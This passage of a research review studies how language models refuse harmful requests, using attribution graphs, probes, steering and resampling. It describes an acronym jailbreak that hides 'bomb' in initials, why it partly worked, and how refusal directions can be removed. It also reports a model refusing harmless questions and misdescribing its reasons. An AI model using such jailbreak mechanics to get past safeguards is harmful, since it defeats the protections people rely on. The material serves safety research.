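which gives 0.92 for $c = 0.70$ and 0.95 for $c = 0.79$. A better independent check is whether a probe trained on one kind of refusal works on the other. Probes trained on safety refusals were 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals. In the opposite direction, accuracy was only 58% to 63%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

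Son and colleagues conclude that safety refusals rely more on a general refusal signal, but the choice of prompts could also explain their results. Many of the knowledge prompts contain fictional or nonexistent names, so a probe could separate them from their controls by detecting those names, without learning anything about refusal. Such a probe would fail on safety prompts about real targets. The probes' high accuracy on their own prompts, around 95%, also fits this explanation.

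The two kinds of refusal differed much more in the last few layers, where the direction that distinguishes them promoted words such as "presently" for knowledge refusals and "illegal" and "privacy" for safety refusals. Son and colleagues call this "commit-then-specify", meaning that the model first commits to refusing and later layers specify the grounds.

Despite that order, a model may represent its reasons before it decides to refuse, rather than make them up afterward. Something in the prompt has to start the refusal, and in Claude's graph, features for a particular danger are active before the general harmful-request features. Son and colleagues recorded activity at the final token of the prompt, after the model had processed the request, so the late layers may be preparing words for grounds that earlier activity had already represented. "Commit-then-specify" describes when the difference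 becomes prominent at that token, but doesn't identify what caused the commitment.

### Does the written reason name what triggered the refusal?

Suppose Claude refuses the bleach request and explains that the mixture is dangerous. The mixture is dangerous, but the explanation also implies that Claude refused for that reason. Researchers would compare this implied claim with the graph.

The danger features lie on the main path to "I", and suppressing them makes the model comply. Requests about either chemical alone do not cause a refusal. By the standard used for the addition example, the evidence that danger triggered the refusal is therefore about as strong as current methods can provide for a single prompt. The labels don't establish a more specific reason, such as the production of chloramine gas, because they describe the danger of mixing household chemicals, and no test separated the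 gas from other things the model associates with that danger. One altered response named chloramine, so the model can produce this detail, but that doesn't show that the detail contributed to the refusal.

Even an accurate stated reason would explain only part of the behaviour. Danger explains why the model didn't write a cheerful advertisement, but not why it refused instead of writing a safety warning. That difference came from the influence of the assistant and refusal features, which a typical refusal does not mention. The omission matters little to a user who wants to know what is wrong with the request, but a developer trying to make the model warn people more often would need to know about those features.

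The weapon refusal is harder to assess. Claude replies that it does not "provide instructions about making weapons, explosives, or other dangerous devices". The categories in this rule fit the features for making a bomb and for dangerous weapon requests, but the graph can't show whether the model applied anything like a rule. The same features would be active if the model had learned to refuse many similar requests and separately learned how such refusals usually continue.

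The knowledge refusal is similarly ambiguous. Claude's response is that it "cannot find a definitive record" of a sports figure named Michael Batkin. Taken literally, this describes a search, but the published path contains only a default refusal strengthened by an unfamiliar name. The sentence fits the graph well if it is a polite way of saying that Claude doesn't recognise the name.

All three graphs trace only the first word of the response, so they don't show what produced the wording of the explanation. The danger features might influence both the refusal and the later mention of danger. Or, after starting to refuse, the model might use the prompt again to generate the most common objection to mixing bleach with ammonia. The explanation would be correct either way, but in the second case only because the most common objection happens to be the real cause of the refusal. The second process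 could also produce an acceptable-sounding but false reason for refusing the prompt about hugging.

A swap like the one from Texas to California could help separate these possibilities. Researchers would replace the features for toxic mixtures with features for another danger, such as fire, without changing the words of the request. If the model still refused but now cited a fire risk, its written reason would depend on the same internal representation as its refusal. If it still cited toxic fumes, the explanation would probably come from the words of the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues only suppressed features in the bleach case, so their results do not distinguish between these possibilities.

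## A jailbreak in which the model spells a harmful word before it refuses

When a user asks openly how to make a bomb, Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses from the first word. Lindsey and colleagues compared that refusal with the model's response to a prompt that hides the word "bomb" in the initials of a nonsense phrase, "Babies Outlive Mustard Block". The prompt asks the model to put the initials together and explain how to make the thing they spell. It also asks for an immediate answer, so the model writes no chain of thought.

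The jailbreak is only partly effective. Claude writes "BOMB", adds one sentence of incomplete instructions that starts with "To make a bomb", and then switches to a refusal that starts with "However".

Someone reading this response would probably assume that Claude decoded the hidden word, understood the request and started to help anyway. Claude doesn't explain how it decoded the phrase or why it began to answer, so there is no stated reasoning to compare with the graph at this point. The graph can still correct the reader's assumption that Claude understood the word it was writing.

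### Writing the word without representing it

"BOMB" is the first token of the response, so the model produces the whole word in a single forward pass. In the attribution graph for that token, features for taking first letters and forming acronyms combine with each word of the phrase. "Babies", for example, helps activate features that promote words starting with B. Others promote an O or M later in the word, and a few promote two letters, such as BO at the start. The published graph has no feature for the whole word or for explosives.

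The letters come together only in the output scores. Each feature adds something to the score of every vocabulary entry that fits it, and the entry that fits the most features wins. If $c_{k,w}$ is the contribution of feature $k$ to the entry $w$, then

$$z_w = \sum_k c_{k,w}, \qquad P(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v}}.$$

The following calculation favors "BOMB" without representing a bomb or even the word "bomb". Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of the first three letters adds 4 to the score of any candidate with that letter in the right place, and that weaker influences add 2 for a final B. "BOMB" then scores 14 and "BOMH" scores 12, which makes "BOMB" $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely. If these were the only candidates, the model would write "BOMH" 12% of the time.

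Claude almost always gets the first three letters right, but about 10% of the time it produces something like "BOMBO" or "BOMH". These errors occur where the graph shows weak support for the spelling, as one group of features for the letter B does not support the output "BOMB" at all. Identifying the word beforehand would have made the correct spelling more likely, so the errors are some evidence that Claude had not done so. They are not proof, since a model could represent a word and still misspell it.

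The claim that the model had no internal representation of the word before spelling it still rests on finding none in the attribution graph, and an error node could hide one. The transcoder does have features for bombs. They are active when the user asks openly and after the model has written "BOMB", so their absence before that point can't be explained by the transcoder never having learned them.

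Lindsey and colleagues also looked for signs of danger in the features active before the model wrote the word, and found faint ones. A feature active on "make one" responds most strongly to text about making weapons, but also to text about making other things. Two features related to harmful requests or refusals were active just before the response, one on the line break and one on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. They reached about 2% of their level on the open request. Another feature on that marker reached 30%, but it is less specific to refusals.

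In this jailbreak, the model does not refuse at first because it has not yet represented the request as harmful. Other jailbreaks weaken the refusal but leave the model's judgement of harm intact. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) takes this distinction from earlier research.

### Representing the topic without the request

Once Claude has written "BOMB", the word becomes part of the input for every later token. Features for bombs and explosives are now active, so the model no longer has to assemble the topic from initials. It still doesn't refuse, and its most likely next word is "To", with a probability of 87%.

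The graph for "To" contains the explosives features, but they don't lead to a refusal. The word comes from features that represent a request for instructions and the start of a set of instructions, including recipes. The graphs for "make", "a" and "bomb" look even simpler. These words come mostly from grammar, copying, and induction, in which a model continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. None of these graphs has a strong path to a refusal.

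The active features in the attribution graph explain why Claude carried on, but not why the refusal features stayed inactive, because the graph includes only active features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore examined the activity on the "BOMB" token directly. They found two features that might have led to a refusal, but these reached only about 30% and 10% of their maximum activity when the request was made openly. This activity may have been too weak to push any later feature over its threshold.

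"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" proposes that the model had represented the topic and the form of the request but had not combined them. In "How do I make a bomb?", "make" and "bomb" are almost adjacent, and the features for making a bomb are active on "bomb". In the jailbreak, the user writes "make one" and the model supplies "BOMB" later, in its response. Attention could in principle carry information from "make" to the "BOMB" token, because the prompt comes before the response. But the features for making a bomb were inactive on that token, which suggests that the attention heads did not connect the two words. When the model restated the request as "To make a bomb", the words were close together again and the features became active.

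#### Supplying the missing feature

To test this, the researchers activated one of the "make a bomb" features on the "BOMB" token at ten times the strength it reached later in the response. For comparison, they activated early-layer features that respond to the word "bomb" in more general contexts, and tried a range of strengths. The table shows the activity of the harmful-request features as a share of their level on the open request.

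| Change at the "BOMB" token | Harmful-request features | Most likely next word | Probability of "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | "To" (87%) | Negligible |
| "Make a bomb" feature, 10 times | 70% | "I" (85%) | 85% |
| General "bomb" feature, 50 times | 22% | "To" (37%) | 6% |

Claude refused immediately when the "make a bomb" feature was active. The general features did not make refusal the most likely outcome at any strength, and the highest probability of refusal they produced was 6%. This comparison matters because any strong disturbance might push a model towards refusing. The general features had a much smaller effect despite being set to a larger multiple, although the two multiples are not measured on a common scale.

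The result also shows that the path from the missing feature to a refusal was working, but the jailbreak prompt had not triggered it. This rules out the explanation that the prompt's unusual format had disabled Claude's refusals altogether, because supplying the feature would then have changed nothing.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the feature's inactivity to a failure of attention, but they tested only the feature, not that failure. Adding the feature produced a refusal only when they let the attention patterns change in response, so attention also plays a part in the repair. They leave open whether models generally have difficulty combining information from a prompt with information from their own response, which might also underlie other jailbreaks.

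The general features had some effect. In the example published for the strongest setting, Claude still began "To make a bomb", but then refused mid-sentence, writing that it could not and would not provide instructions. These features may have made Claude more ready to refuse once the request was in plain words.

### Carrying on after the request is clear

After "To make a bomb", both relevant "making a bomb" features are active at roughly 80% of their level on the open request. Claude usually continues anyway, so recognition alone is not enough to make it refuse.

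Lindsey and colleagues describe two competing tendencies at this stage, one to refuse and one to finish the explanation already under way. The graph has features for refusals and harmful requests on one side and features for giving instructions on the other. They examined the model's likely continuations at successive points in the response to see how the balance between the two shifts.

| Point in the response | How likely the model is to turn to a refusal |
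|---|---|
| After "BOMB" | Negligible |
| After "To make a bomb," | About 5% |
| After the next word | About 30% |
| After the first specific ingredient | Under 1% at each later step until a comma or full stop |
| At the start of a new sentence | Very likely, most often with "However" |

The probability of refusal falls to almost nothing at the point where the harmful content becomes specific. If refusal depended only on recognizing harm, the probability would rise as the response became more obviously harmful. Nothing suggests that the model has stopped recognizing the request as harmful at that point, but a refusal fits less easily into the sentence there.

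At the comma, the model can still write "I" and refuse. One word later, the sentence needs an object for its verb. In about 30% of continuations, the model supplies a vague object, then says it will not give specifics. Once it has named a particular ingredient, English grammar strongly favours completing the list. The researchers checked each plausible alternative word by hand and found that the model almost always kept listing ingredients until the end of the clause or sentence. They also report that the refusal features promote ending the sentence, but that this has little effect where ending it would be ungrammatical.

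Lindsey and colleagues attribute the continuation to grammar and to self-consistency, the tendency to go on as one has begun, but their measurements don't separate the two. Breaking off a list after one item is ungrammatical and also unusual for someone giving instructions, and either could explain a probability above 99%. The vague continuations show that Claude can sometimes refuse without breaking grammar, by turning the sentence into a refusal. Lindsey and colleagues compare this difficulty in stopping to attacks that supply the first words of a compliant answer, though in the acronym case the model writes those words itself.

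The published response is one of several that Claude was likely to give. If 5% of responses turn to a refusal at the comma and 30% of the rest do so after the next word, then

$$1 - 0.95 \times 0.70 \approx 0.34,$$

so about a third would refuse before naming anything specific. This is a rough figure, since it assumes that the 30% applies however the sentence continues after the comma. The outcome is also sensitive to details that have nothing to do with the request. When the researchers replaced "Mustard" with another word beginning with M, Claude became very likely to refuse at the comma. The hidden word and the request were the same, so an explanation of the original response does not automatically cover even a close variant.

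### Why the refusal begins with a new sentence

Claude begins to refuse, with the word "However", right after the first full stop in the instructions it writes. Lindsey and colleagues traced this word to two main sources. One is a group of harmful-request features, which are activated by features for making a bomb that are active on the model's own words. The other is a group of "new sentence" features, some of which respond to full stops. Together, the two groups promote words such as "but" and "however".

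A separate group of refusal features opposes "However" and promotes "I", the word Claude begins with when it refuses an openly harmful request. The graph therefore shows two forms of refusal competing, one that contrasts with the preceding sentence and one that does not refer to it.

On this reading, the new-sentence features determine how Claude words its refusal. To test whether these features also determine if Claude refuses at all, the researchers set them to zero in the original model. They ran the experiment twice, first holding the attention patterns at their recorded values and then letting them change.

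| New-sentence features | Attention patterns | Most likely next word | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Unchanged | "However" (59%) | Refuses |
| Set to zero | Frozen | "I" (81%) | Refuses directly |
| Set to zero | Free to change | A word that continues the instructions (98%) | Complies |

With attention frozen, the result closely matches the graph. The probability of "However" drops to 7%, "I" replaces it, and Claude still refuses. A researcher who ran only this version could reasonably conclude that a new sentence affects only the style of the refusal.

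The same intervention stops the refusal when attention is free to change. The two runs differ only in whether attention could respond, so the intervention's effect on whether the model refuses or complies must pass through attention. The graph shows a real path, but not the one that matters most for safety.

It is not known which attention heads are involved or which tokens they attend to differently. The start of a sentence may cause the model to attend to the request, or to its own restatement of it, when generating what comes next. Alternatively, removing the new-sentence features might make the model continue as though its list had not ended, for the same reason it continued after the first ingredient. Both explanations fit the 98% figure, and attribution graphs that treat attention patterns as fixed can't show which is correct.

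This gap is more serious than the one in the hinted cosine problem, where the graph still correctly showed that the user's suggested answer influenced the calculation. In the jailbreak, someone relying on the graph and the standard frozen-attention test would have predicted the wrong response. Lindsey and colleagues found the error because they ran the second version of the test.

They also changed the prompt in a way that this result suggested, and found that the jailbreak became somewhat more effective.

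Across their case studies, Lindsey and colleagues noticed that Claude often stores important information on punctuation and line breaks. In the rhyming couplet, the planned word was active on the line break before the second line. When a user makes a harmful request, the harmful-request features are often active on the line breaks between the request and the response. A full stop might therefore be where the model collects information about the preceding text, as well as where grammar allows it to change direction. The researchers ask whether punctuation generally helps jailbroken models correct themselves, but one response isn't enough to answer that.

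### What the stated reason leaves unexplained

Nobody traced the computation behind Claude's closing remark that giving details would be "unethical and potentially illegal". The graph for "However" is compatible with that stated reason, because harmful-request features contribute to the word.

Claude's stated reason, that giving instructions for a bomb is unethical, cannot explain when it refused. Giving them was just as unethical at the first word of the response as after the first sentence, so if that alone had determined Claude's behaviour, it would have refused at once. The response doesn't mention what caused the delay. The model represented the request as one for making a bomb only after restating it, and by then it was partway through a sentence, which it tended to finish before refusing.

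Claude's ethical reason for refusing leaves out that the model recognised the request late and that its refusal depended on reaching the end of a sentence. By the standards used for the addition example, this is an omission rather than a contradiction, because Claude gives no explanation of its timing that the graph could show to be false. The omission matters little to a user who wants to know why the model won't continue, but the missing details are the most useful part for a developer.

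Claude's statement that it cannot give "detailed" instructions could also mislead readers by suggesting that it stopped after the first sentence because of a deliberate policy of providing a general outline but not details. The measurements give little support to that reading. Under such a policy, Claude should become more likely to refuse as the content gets more specific, but it was more likely to refuse before it had named any ingredient than while it was naming them. The word "detailed" may simply make the refusal sound consistent with what came before it, but checking this would require a graph for that word.

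### A related prompt that Claude refuses

The explanation of the acronym jailbreak centers on the combination of "make" and "bomb", but a second prompt shows that other things can also trigger a refusal. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a set of preliminary results, the user writes "bomb" as four separate letters and asks how to make one. Claude refuses immediately.

The researchers had intended this prompt as an intermediate case between the open request and the successful jailbreak. They expected the same mechanism, and the response was consistent with that, but the graph gave reason to doubt it. It shows the model assembling the letters into "bomb", which activates features for bombs and weapons, then harmful-request features, and then "I". They found no features specific to making a bomb. The word "make" weakly promotes one early harmful-request feature and otherwise contributes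 little to the refusal.

This appears to contradict the explanation for the acronym case, in which Claude represented the topic of bombs but complied until it also represented a request to make one. The earlier intervention showed that activating a "make a bomb" feature is enough to cause a refusal, but not that the feature is necessary. The spelled-out prompt indicates that Claude can refuse a request about bombs without it.

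To test whether the topic alone caused the refusal, Anthropic openly asked Claude how to detect a bomb, a harmless control that the study of the plain refusal lacked. Claude answered with safety advice. A "bomb" feature that promotes several harmful-request features in the spelled-out case was even more active on this question, so it can't have caused the refusal on its own.

Tracing the early harmful-request features further back leads mostly to error nodes, and the graph shows no other cause. The researchers speculate that separated letters resemble jailbreaks that Claude learned to refuse in training. They looked for direct evidence of this, such as a feature for obscured text that feeds the harmful-request features, but found none.

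#### Testing the graph with a harmless verb

The graph could not explain the refusal, but it led to a prediction. If "make" has little effect on the refusal, Claude should still refuse when "detect" replaces it, even though the request is now harmless. Claude did refuse, but it complied fully when the researchers made the same replacement in the acronym prompt.

| How the word appears | Asked how to make one | Asked how to detect one |
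|---|---|---|
| Written normally | Refuses | Answers |
| Hidden in initials | Begins to answer, then refuses | Answers |
| Spelled as separate letters | Refuses | Refuses |

The verb matters in the first two rows but not in the third. The refusals in the "make" column alone give no reason to suspect that they have different causes. The graph showed that this was possible, and changing one word was then enough to confirm it without looking inside the model.

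The table also gives some independent support to the original account of the acronym jailbreak. When the prompt uses the initials, Claude gives a complete answer about detection but breaks off its answer about making, so the topic alone does not produce the late refusal. The table can't confirm the internal sequence, in which the relevant features become active only when the model restates the request. The evidence for that sequence is still the recorded activity and the intervention at the "BOMB" token.

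The feature labels are also uncertain. Some features in the spelled-out graph looked specific to making bombs in the examples Anthropic published, which came from a narrow dataset. On more varied text, one of them also responded to usernames containing "bomb" and to the bomb emoji. The researchers had used a different, internal dataset to place this feature in the general "bomb" group and another among the harmful-request features. In the acronym case, both examples and an intervention support the "make a bomb" label. In the intervention, a specific feature and a general one had very different effects.

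#### Grammar can also keep a refusal going

Claude refused the harmless question about detection by writing that it does not give advice about "creating explosives or weapons". This wrongly implies that the user had asked for such advice. The sentence is nearly the same as the one Claude used to refuse the harmful version.

Anthropic traced where the word "creating" came from. In the graph, the concept of a bomb, taken from earlier in the text, combines with features for naming something harmful that the assistant would refuse to do. The model had already written "I do not provide", so it had to name something it won't provide. Creating explosives fits the topic and is a typical thing to refuse. Grammar and consistency led the model to continue a refusal although the request was harmless, just as they led it to continue a harmful sentence in the acronym case after it had recognised the request.

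The researchers tested both sets of features by suppressing them in the original model. When they suppressed the features for saying "bomb", the features for saying "making" fell to 1% of their original activity, and Claude refused to identify or detect specific people, which is something it does normally refuse but is unrelated to bombs. When they suppressed the refusal features, Claude completed the sentence with "bomb detection", which describes the request correctly but is not something Claude normally refuses.

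The second result is more revealing because it shows that the model had an accurate description available, but the pressure to name something worth refusing displaced it. For the bleach and ammonia refusal, researchers could not tell whether danger had shaped Claude's explanation from the start or whether the model began to refuse and then produced a suitable objection. Here, the interventions favour the second process for one word of one refusal. They don't show why Claude began to refuse, so they can't rule out that its stated policy against helping to create explosives played a part. But Claude's sentence is clearly wrong about what the user wanted, and the graph shows how a refusal already in progress could produce that error.

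## Explanations given before and after a refusal

In the circuit studies of harmful requests, Claude 3.5 Haiku writes no chain of thought, and nobody asks it afterwards why it refused. Other researchers have studied both kinds of explanation, mostly in open models, but without attribution graphs. They resample parts of the written reasoning, train probes on the model's activations, or steer those activations. With these methods they can show that written reasoning affects a refusal, or that a model predicts its own refusals badly, but they can't trace the steps that led to a particular word.

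### Where the chain of thought settles the outcome

A model that answers directly has to start refusing or complying at its first word, which is why Lindsey and colleagues could trace a refusal from "I". A reasoning model writes a chain of thought first, so the outcome could depend on anything it writes there. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) looked for the point where the outcome is decided in four open models. Three are distilled models, and the fourth is GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about its safety policies before answering. When a user asks GPT-OSS-20B for help setting up a drug laboratory, its chain of thought describes the request as disallowed and refers to a policy on illicit behaviour.

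The researchers began by checking that the chain of thought matters at all. For each of 1,946 harmful or borderline requests, a model wrote five chains of thought and then five responses to each chain. An automatic evaluator, which did not see the reasoning, scored every response from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. Let $s_i$ be the list of all scores for request $i$, and $s_{ij}$ the scores that followed chain of thought $j$. The researchers compared

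$$\sigma[s_i] \quad \text{with} \quad \frac{1}{k_i}\sum_{j}\sigma[s_{ij}],$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $k_i$ is the number of chains. Suppose a model writes two chains of thought, and every response scores 0 after one and 1 after the other. The overall spread is 0.5, but the spread within each chain is zero, so the choice of chain accounts for the whole difference.

Fixing the chain of thought reduced the spread in all four models. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average spread within a chain was 0.003. The model's activity at the end of the prompt is the same in every run, so it can't explain why the model refuses in one run and complies in another. The difference has to come from what the model happened to write. This argument applies only to requests that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies with. When a model refuses every time, the refusal may be determined before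 the reasoning begins, or every chain may reach the same conclusion.

To find where a mixed outcome becomes settled, Yamaguchi and colleagues used a form of resampling:

1. They split a chain of thought into sentences.
2. They kept only the opening part and had the model write the rest of the reasoning and the response ten times.
3. They scored the ten responses, then repeated the process with one more sentence kept.

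If the ten responses include both refusals and compliant answers, the model could still refuse or comply at that point. Once all ten refuse or all ten comply, the text so far has probably determined which it will do.

The researchers applied this to 32 requests per model, chosen because the outcome varied greatly between chains of thought but very little within each chain. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, the first sentence often settled the outcome. In GPT-OSS-20B, the shift toward an outcome was more gradual. Training on safety policies could explain this if it led the model to reason about them as it wrote, but the two models differ in too many other ways to tell.

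Small differences in the first sentence could determine whether the model complied. For a request about identity theft, R1-Distill-Llama-8B continued each of several opening sentences 15 times. Its continuations averaged a compliance score of 0.00 when the opening described someone asking the model for this information, and 0.98 when a similar opening presented the question as the model's own. The openings had broadly similar effects on another model distilled from R1.

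Neither sentence gives a reason to refuse. If the model then writes that identity theft harms its victims, that reason appears after the refusal is already predictable. The reason may still matter, because the model wrote new reasoning in all 15 continuations and the test didn't show what would happen without it. Later lines of a calculation can be needed to reach the result even when the first line determines it. Resampling therefore shows when a refusal becomes predictable, but not which later reasons contributed to it.

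### Steering with the reasoning fixed, removed or regenerated

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated the influence of the written reasoning from that of the model's activations. They gave 100 harmful requests to R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which normally refuses all of them, and steered the model by shifting its activations away from a refusal direction. The table shows how often the model complied.

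| Chain of thought | No steering | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 39% |
| Removed | – | 70% |
| Regenerated under steering | 48% | 94% |

The 48% figure is the clearest evidence that the chain of thought affects the model's answer. The researchers generated a chain of thought under steering, switched the steering off, and had the model answer after reading it. Only the reasoning differed from the normal run, yet the model complied with nearly half of the requests it would otherwise have refused.

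With the changed reasoning alone, the model complied with 48% of requests, and this rose to 94% when the steering stayed on. Steering with the original reasoning in place reversed only 39% of refusals, even at the best layer. The two separate effects add up to 87 percentage points, close to the 94% from combining them. On these requests, then, both the model's internal activity and its written reasoning supported the refusal.

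Yang and colleagues also conclude that the original reasoning was restoring the refusal, based on the rise from 39% to 70%. This conclusion is less certain because their comparison doesn't include a run with both the reasoning and the steering removed. A model trained to reason before it answers might refuse less often when it can't reason, even without steering, so some of the rise could have nothing to do with resistance to steering.

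These results don't show that the stated reasons are faithful. On an informal reading, the original chains of thought stressed ethical objections and the steered ones left them out. But the researchers did not test whether deleting the ethical sentences increased compliance, and they say they have not established faithfulness. A chain of thought might influence the answer mainly through a line such as "I should decline", in which case the ethical argument before it could be replaced without changing the answer. The study also covers only one small model.

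In a related intervention, Yamaguchi and colleagues removed a refusal direction from the activations of all four of their models. Harmful compliance rose in each model, but less reliably than in earlier work on models without a chain of thought. Performance on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5% to 30%. Refusal seems harder to separate from the rest of the reasoning in these models, which is consistent with refusal depending partly on the text of the chain of thought.

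### The refusal cliff

The resampling results suggest that a model's compliance can be settled very early. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) describe what looks like the opposite pattern in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*. They trained a probe to predict from a model's activity whether it would refuse, then applied the probe at every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. They call the probe's predicted probability of refusal the refusal score.

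In several reasoning models that often comply with harmful requests, the score rose during the reasoning and levelled off at about the same value as in safer models. It then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, a fixed sequence that closes the reasoning before the answer begins. The researchers call this drop the refusal cliff and interpret it as the model suppressing an intention to refuse. Safer models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning, showed little or no drop, and in some the score rose.

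The cliff could explain why a model recognises a request as harmful in its reasoning and then answers anyway. The recognition in the text might be accurate, but something later in the computation prevents the refusal that someone monitoring the chain of thought would expect.

Yin and colleagues traced much of the drop to a small set of attention heads whose output lowers the refusal score. Disabling 3% of these heads cut the share of harmful responses to below 10%. They chose the heads by their effect on the probe's score, so the change in behaviour is good evidence that the score measures something relevant to refusal.

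But the probe may not measure an intention to refuse. In its training data, all the refusals came from a set of harmful requests and all the ordinary responses from general conversations, so the probe could tell them apart by detecting a harmful subject. The high scores during the reasoning would then mean that the model still represents the request as harmful, which models can do while complying. The probe also learned from the final token of each training sequence, so its accuracy of over 95% may not carry over to readings in the middle of a chain of thought.

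*When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the first problem by comparing harmful requests that Qwen3-4B refused with harmful requests it answered. When the model's thinking mode was off, activity shortly before the response distinguished the two groups. When it was on, the signals for refusal and compliance overlapped throughout the written reasoning, although harmful and harmless requests were still easy to tell apart. This favours the view that activity during the reasoning represents harm more clearly than it represents a decision. However, the evidence comes from a different model, and the researchers averaged the activity over many reasoning tokens, which could hide a brief signal.

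R1-Distill-Llama-8B was among the models in both the resampling study and the cliff study, so a difference between models can't explain the contrast. The requests do differ, because Yamaguchi and colleagues chose ones with mixed outcomes. Both results could also hold on the same request, if the first sentence makes compliance almost certain while the probe continues to register harm until the reasoning ends. Running the probe on the resampled chains would test this. If the score stays high after all ten continuations comply, it can't be measuring what the model is going to do.

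The findings also seem to conflict on whether written reasoning makes a model safer. When Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short, the cliff shrank and the models refused more often. Yan and colleagues found that turning on thinking mode raised the rate of harmful responses in all four Qwen3 models they compared, from 7.6% to 23.1% in the largest. But in Yang and colleagues' steering experiment, the original reasoning helped to preserve the refusal. The choice of requests probably explains the difference. Yang and colleagues used only requests that the model refused, so the reasoning they fixed in place had led to a refusal. If a model's reasoning tends to lead it to follow instructions, removing that reasoning makes refusal more likely.

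### Can a model predict its own refusals?

A model that can explain its refusals should at least be able to predict them. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then sent them the same request in a new conversation. The 300 requests covered ten sensitive topics and ranged from plainly safe to plainly harmful, with two paraphrases of each.

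| Model | All requests | Requests it usually answers | Requests it usually refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 77.8% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 66.0% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 55.6% | 66.7% |

The last two columns cover only requests on which a model's behaviour varied with the wording. Predictions were much worse for these requests, partly because nobody can reliably predict behaviour that changes from one paraphrase to the next.

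Llama's low overall score has another cause. Gondil measured how well each model distinguished the requests it would refuse from those it would answer with

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate}),$$

where a hit is a correctly predicted refusal, a false alarm is a predicted refusal that did not happen, and $z$ converts a proportion to a position on the normal curve. Llama scored 3.29, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.5's 3.25. It distinguished the requests well but predicted refusal far too often. Claude Sonnet 4 made the same kind of error on a smaller scale, with 60 false alarms and only three unexpected refusals. An explanation from such a model could overstate how cautious it is.

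High accuracy on this test doesn't require any access to the model's internal state. Two thirds of the requests came from the three least harmful levels, and the models almost never refused those in the middle level. They refused 57% of the requests in the fourth level. If they also answered everything in the two safest levels and refused everything in the most harmful one, then someone who knew only the level and predicted refusal for the top two would be right

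$$\frac{10 + 10(0.997) + 5(0.57) + 5}{30} \approx 93\%$$

of the time. That matches Claude Sonnet 4's score. The calculation is rough, but it shows that a good sense of what sounds harmful could produce most of these results.

A better test of self-knowledge compares a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it. *Looking Inward* (2024) made this comparison for sycophancy, testing predictions of whether a hint or a follow-up question would influence the model's answer. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to predict its own behaviour was right 74.5% of the time, against a 50% baseline. GPT-4o, trained to predict the same Llama model, was right 76.5% of the time, so Llama's accuracy is not evidence of privileged access to its own workings. Gondil's study lacks this comparison, so it can't show whether the models knew something about their refusals that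 an outsider would not.

Even privileged access would not be enough for a good explanation. A model might know that it will refuse the request to advertise a mixture of bleach and ammonia without knowing whether the cause is the toxic gas, the word "ammonia" or something else.

### Training on self-explanations

Models may describe their refusals inaccurately because nothing in their training requires the description to match the behaviour. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, added this requirement. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to describe how it handles a category of requests, including what it will refuse and under what conditions, and separately sampled its responses to actual requests in that category. A panel of model-based judges scored whether each response fitted the description, and reinforcement learning rewarded agreement between the two.

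Agreement between a model's description of itself and its behavior can improve because the description becomes more accurate or because the behavior changes to match it. The researchers trained the descriptions and the behavior separately, each time keeping the other close to its original form. To test the descriptions, they had another model, Gemini, use them to write one request that Llama should refuse and one that it should answer.

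| Version of Llama | Refused when the description implied refusal | Success rate of harmful requests in a separate safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36% | 15% |
| Trained to describe itself better | 92% | Somewhat lower |
| Trained to follow its descriptions | 62% | 0.5% |

Training the descriptions affected predictability far more than training the behaviour did, and Llama still answered 99% of the requests it was supposed to answer. Training the behaviour made the model much safer but raised its refusal rate on ordinary requests from 1% to about 10%. A developer who reports that a model's explanations now match its refusals therefore needs to say whether the explanations or the refusals changed.

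On a set of 400 borderline requests, Gemini predicted Llama's refusals slightly less accurately with the original descriptions than without them. Many readers would have found those descriptions reasonable. According to them, for example, the model would not produce content that invokes discrimination, but it did so when asked.

An explanation can also be consistent simply because it is vague. Without extra constraints, the models tended to settle on principles such as "be safe", which fit almost any response. Pres and colleagues prevented this by asking for specific conditions and by using judges with different ethical outlooks, who were likely to disagree about a vague rule.

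The researchers judge an explanation by whether it lets someone predict the model's behaviour. Refusing only when a prompt contains the word "bomb" would be a poor policy, they note, but a useful explanation if it were accurate. This is a weaker requirement than faithfulness in the sense used for the addition example, where Claude's claim that it carried the one correctly predicts "95" although the graph shows a different method. Similarly, a rule against giving weapons instructions predicts that Claude will refuse an open request, whatever features produce the refusal, but it fails on the acronym jailbreak, which Claude starts to answer. The researchers did not test deliberately adversarial requests and expect their method to miss rare behaviour.

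Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, came closer to asking for a cause. They trained Qwen3-8B to say whether its response would change without a particular part of the prompt. In the refusal version, this part described the user, for example as a fiction writer or a kindergarten teacher. If the model refuses the teacher but would answer without that description, the correct explanation is that the response would change.

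The training examples described the model's behaviour before training, but that behaviour shifted slightly during training. This let the researchers check whether the model had memorised the old descriptions. Where the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 63% of the time for refusals and about 80% in two tests of sycophancy. The effect disappeared when the training did nothing to keep the behaviour close to the original.

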